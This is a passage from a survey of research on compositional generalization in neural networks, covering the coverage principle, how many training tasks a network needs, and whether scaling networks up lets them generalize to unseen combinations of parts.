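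Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar errors in three types of deep network trained on pairs of handwritten digits or photographs. The networks underestimated unseen sums and did worse than chance on the hardest context task, but better than chance on the easier ones. The theory doesn't predict the exact size of these errors, because the networks' features change during training.

Learning features can also help, because networks that do so can infer that A matches C. An image network failed when the digits lay on top of each other and improved as they moved apart. The restriction to addition therefore comes from how a model learns, and a different way of learning can overcome it.

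### Models that swap equivalent parts

A different kind of limit applies to learners that generalize by swapping parts of an input. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea behind the coverage principle. Two fragments are "functionally k-equivalent" if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same output in each. The "k-coverage" of a training set contains every input that we can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments.

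In Li's task with three binary digits, the training inputs 011 and 101 both give 0, so the fragments 01 and 10 are equivalent when the third digit is 1. Replacing 01 with 10 in the training input 010 gives the test input 100, and the correct answer for both is 1. The other test input can be derived in the same way. Yet the ordinary network in Li's experiment got both test inputs wrong in all 25 runs.

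Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because one shared context is usually too little evidence. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on tasks of the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ were random tables over 50 symbols. With 5,000 training examples, every test input that combined familiar steps was already in the 1-coverage. But even with 10,000 examples, the network learned inputs with few supporting contexts slowly or not at all, and those with many much faster. Its accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 2%.

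Chang and colleagues also prove how much data such a learner needs. If there are n symbols and the learner requires k shared contexts, the number of training examples has to grow roughly as n^c, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the value of 2.25 for k = 2. At this rate, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by almost five. The exponent did not change when the network grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For a task with three steps, the exponent was 2.58, but it fell to 1.76 when the network also learned from the intermediate results.

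Swapping works less well if one part of the input affects the output in two ways. In another task, x₂ entered both the first and the second step, so two fragments with the same intermediate result were interchangeable only if they also had the same x₂. The network did not generalize fully even when its training data contained almost all possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data it reached 96%, but it still represented the same intermediate result differently for each x₂. Training on intermediate results reduced this problem but did not remove it.

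These limits apply only to learners that rely on swapping. Chang and colleagues used random tables to exclude other methods, but they describe two other methods that could work on more regular tasks. A learner might discover that the order of two inputs never matters, or that the same operation occurs at several steps. Swapping also can't produce the blue circle if each picture counts as one output, because no two cells of the grid have the same picture. A learner that adds a color to an outline doesn't have this problem.

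### Covering subtasks instead of tasks

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* gives the most favorable result on how many training tasks are needed. It studies tasks with T steps and D possible subtasks at each step, which makes D^T tasks in total. A suitable learner needs to train on about D ln(100DT) of them, chosen at random. In the earlier example with ten subtasks and five steps, this is 86 of 100,000 tasks. The learner then identifies a new task correctly at least 98% of the time, given unlimited examples of each training task and enough demonstrations of the new one.

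This small number of tasks is enough because each task shows a subtask at every step, so the sample only has to be large enough to include all D subtasks at each of the T positions. The theorem again assumes identifiability, which here means that replacing the subtask at any step changes the distribution of outputs by at least a fixed amount. This lets the learner recognize each subtask from examples.

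Each task in the main experiment was to determine whether a string of bits had an odd number of 1s at a particular set of secret positions. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 such tasks. A transformer trained on about 122 of them was over 95% accurate on the others, but only when it also learned to produce a running result after each secret position. Without these steps, networks did little better than chance in a simpler version with two secret positions, however many tasks they trained on.

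The choice of training tasks can matter more than their number. In a version with ten bits and three secret positions, listed in increasing order, the researchers removed every task whose second secret position was 5. Accuracy on the removed tasks was 45.6%, about the same as guessing, even though 100 of the 120 tasks remained and some of them had 5 as the first or third position. When the researchers instead removed every task that included both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%. The network could combine two familiar positions it had never seen together, but it could not use a familiar position at a step where it had never appeared.

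### Does scale solve the problem?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) are more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They find that ordinary networks generalize compositionally if the training data and the network are large enough and the training tasks cover the task space well.

Their definition excludes most of the rules in the no-free-lunch theorem. A family of tasks counts as compositional only if the program that combines the parts stays relatively short as the number of parts per task grows. A program that lists every combination separately, like the one for the photographs, would grow exponentially. This requirement applies to a series of increasingly large families, so it can't rule out a single small grid.

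In the main experiment, each part, or module, is a table of weights. A task consists of up to K of the M modules, each multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1. The weighted modules add up to form a small "teacher" network, which turns 16 input numbers into 16 output numbers:

y = Ω ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x).

Here Θₖ is a module, zₖ is its multiplier, and Ω is a table that all the tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary "student" network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce y. The test uses combinations of modules that weren't in the student's training data.

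The student did better as the number of training tasks increased, and the number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger students also did better, even though a larger network can memorize more. With 16 modules and up to three per task, there are 696 combinations. The table shows how well students with four layers of 1,024 units did on unseen combinations (an R² of 1 is perfect). The table also includes a second family of tasks, in which the network had to choose the best actions in a small grid world for new combinations of goals.

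| Description of the task | Weighted modules (R²) | Grid world (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| list of modules or goals | 1.00 | 92% |
| the same list, rotated | 1.00 | 92% |
| instruction in words | 1.00 | 92% |
| list scrambled by a reversible network | 0.95 | 82% |
| list with its number ranges shuffled | 0.98 | 84% |
| examples of inputs and outputs | 0.97 | not tested |

A linear formula could recover the modules from the internal activity of student networks that generalized well, even when the description was scrambled. The networks therefore don't need a description that already separates the modules.

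Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can imitate any such teacher with a number of units that grows only in proportion to M. They suggest that training finds this compact solution because networks tend to learn simple solutions, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved this.

Coverage means that every module occurs in training, which is the compositional support that Wiedemer and colleagues also require. The training tasks must also be "connected", meaning that the modules don't fall into groups that never mix. Suppose an output is the sum of one value for color and one for shape, and training shows green only with triangles and triangles only with green. We can add 1 to the value for green and subtract 1 from the value for triangles without changing any training output. But this increases the prediction for a green circle by 1, so the training data don't determine the right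 answer.

In the color-and-shape grid, the training sets that meet this condition are exactly the 204 from which additive rules can reach every cell. Redhardt and colleagues show that if the condition fails, two different teachers can produce identical training data, so scale cannot guarantee success. Assuming identifiability rules this problem out.

When they broke either condition in their experiments, students did worse. Performance also fell noticeably when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were especially common. Pruthi and colleagues relate such conditions to their own measure of coverage, which is continuous and so can also reflect parts that are rare but not absent.

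Scale isn't enough for every task, even with good coverage. Pruthi and colleagues used random letter tables, and their training data almost certainly included every table in every position. Networks that learned only from final outputs still scored zero on unseen sequences, and extra layers didn't help.

The results most likely differ because the parts combine in different ways. In the first family that Redhardt and colleagues studied, the modules are added together before a single nonlinear step, so their order doesn't matter. With the letter tables, each step uses the output of the previous one, and a network trained only on the final output has to learn all the steps at once. Redhardt and colleagues found that a teacher with three hidden layers was noticeably harder to learn, which fits this explanation, although more training tasks still helped.

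Their recommendation to cover the task space is also hard to apply outside artificial tasks. They could control coverage because they had built the modules. For most real data, nobody knows how the parts combine, so it is unclear which training examples would provide the necessary coverage.
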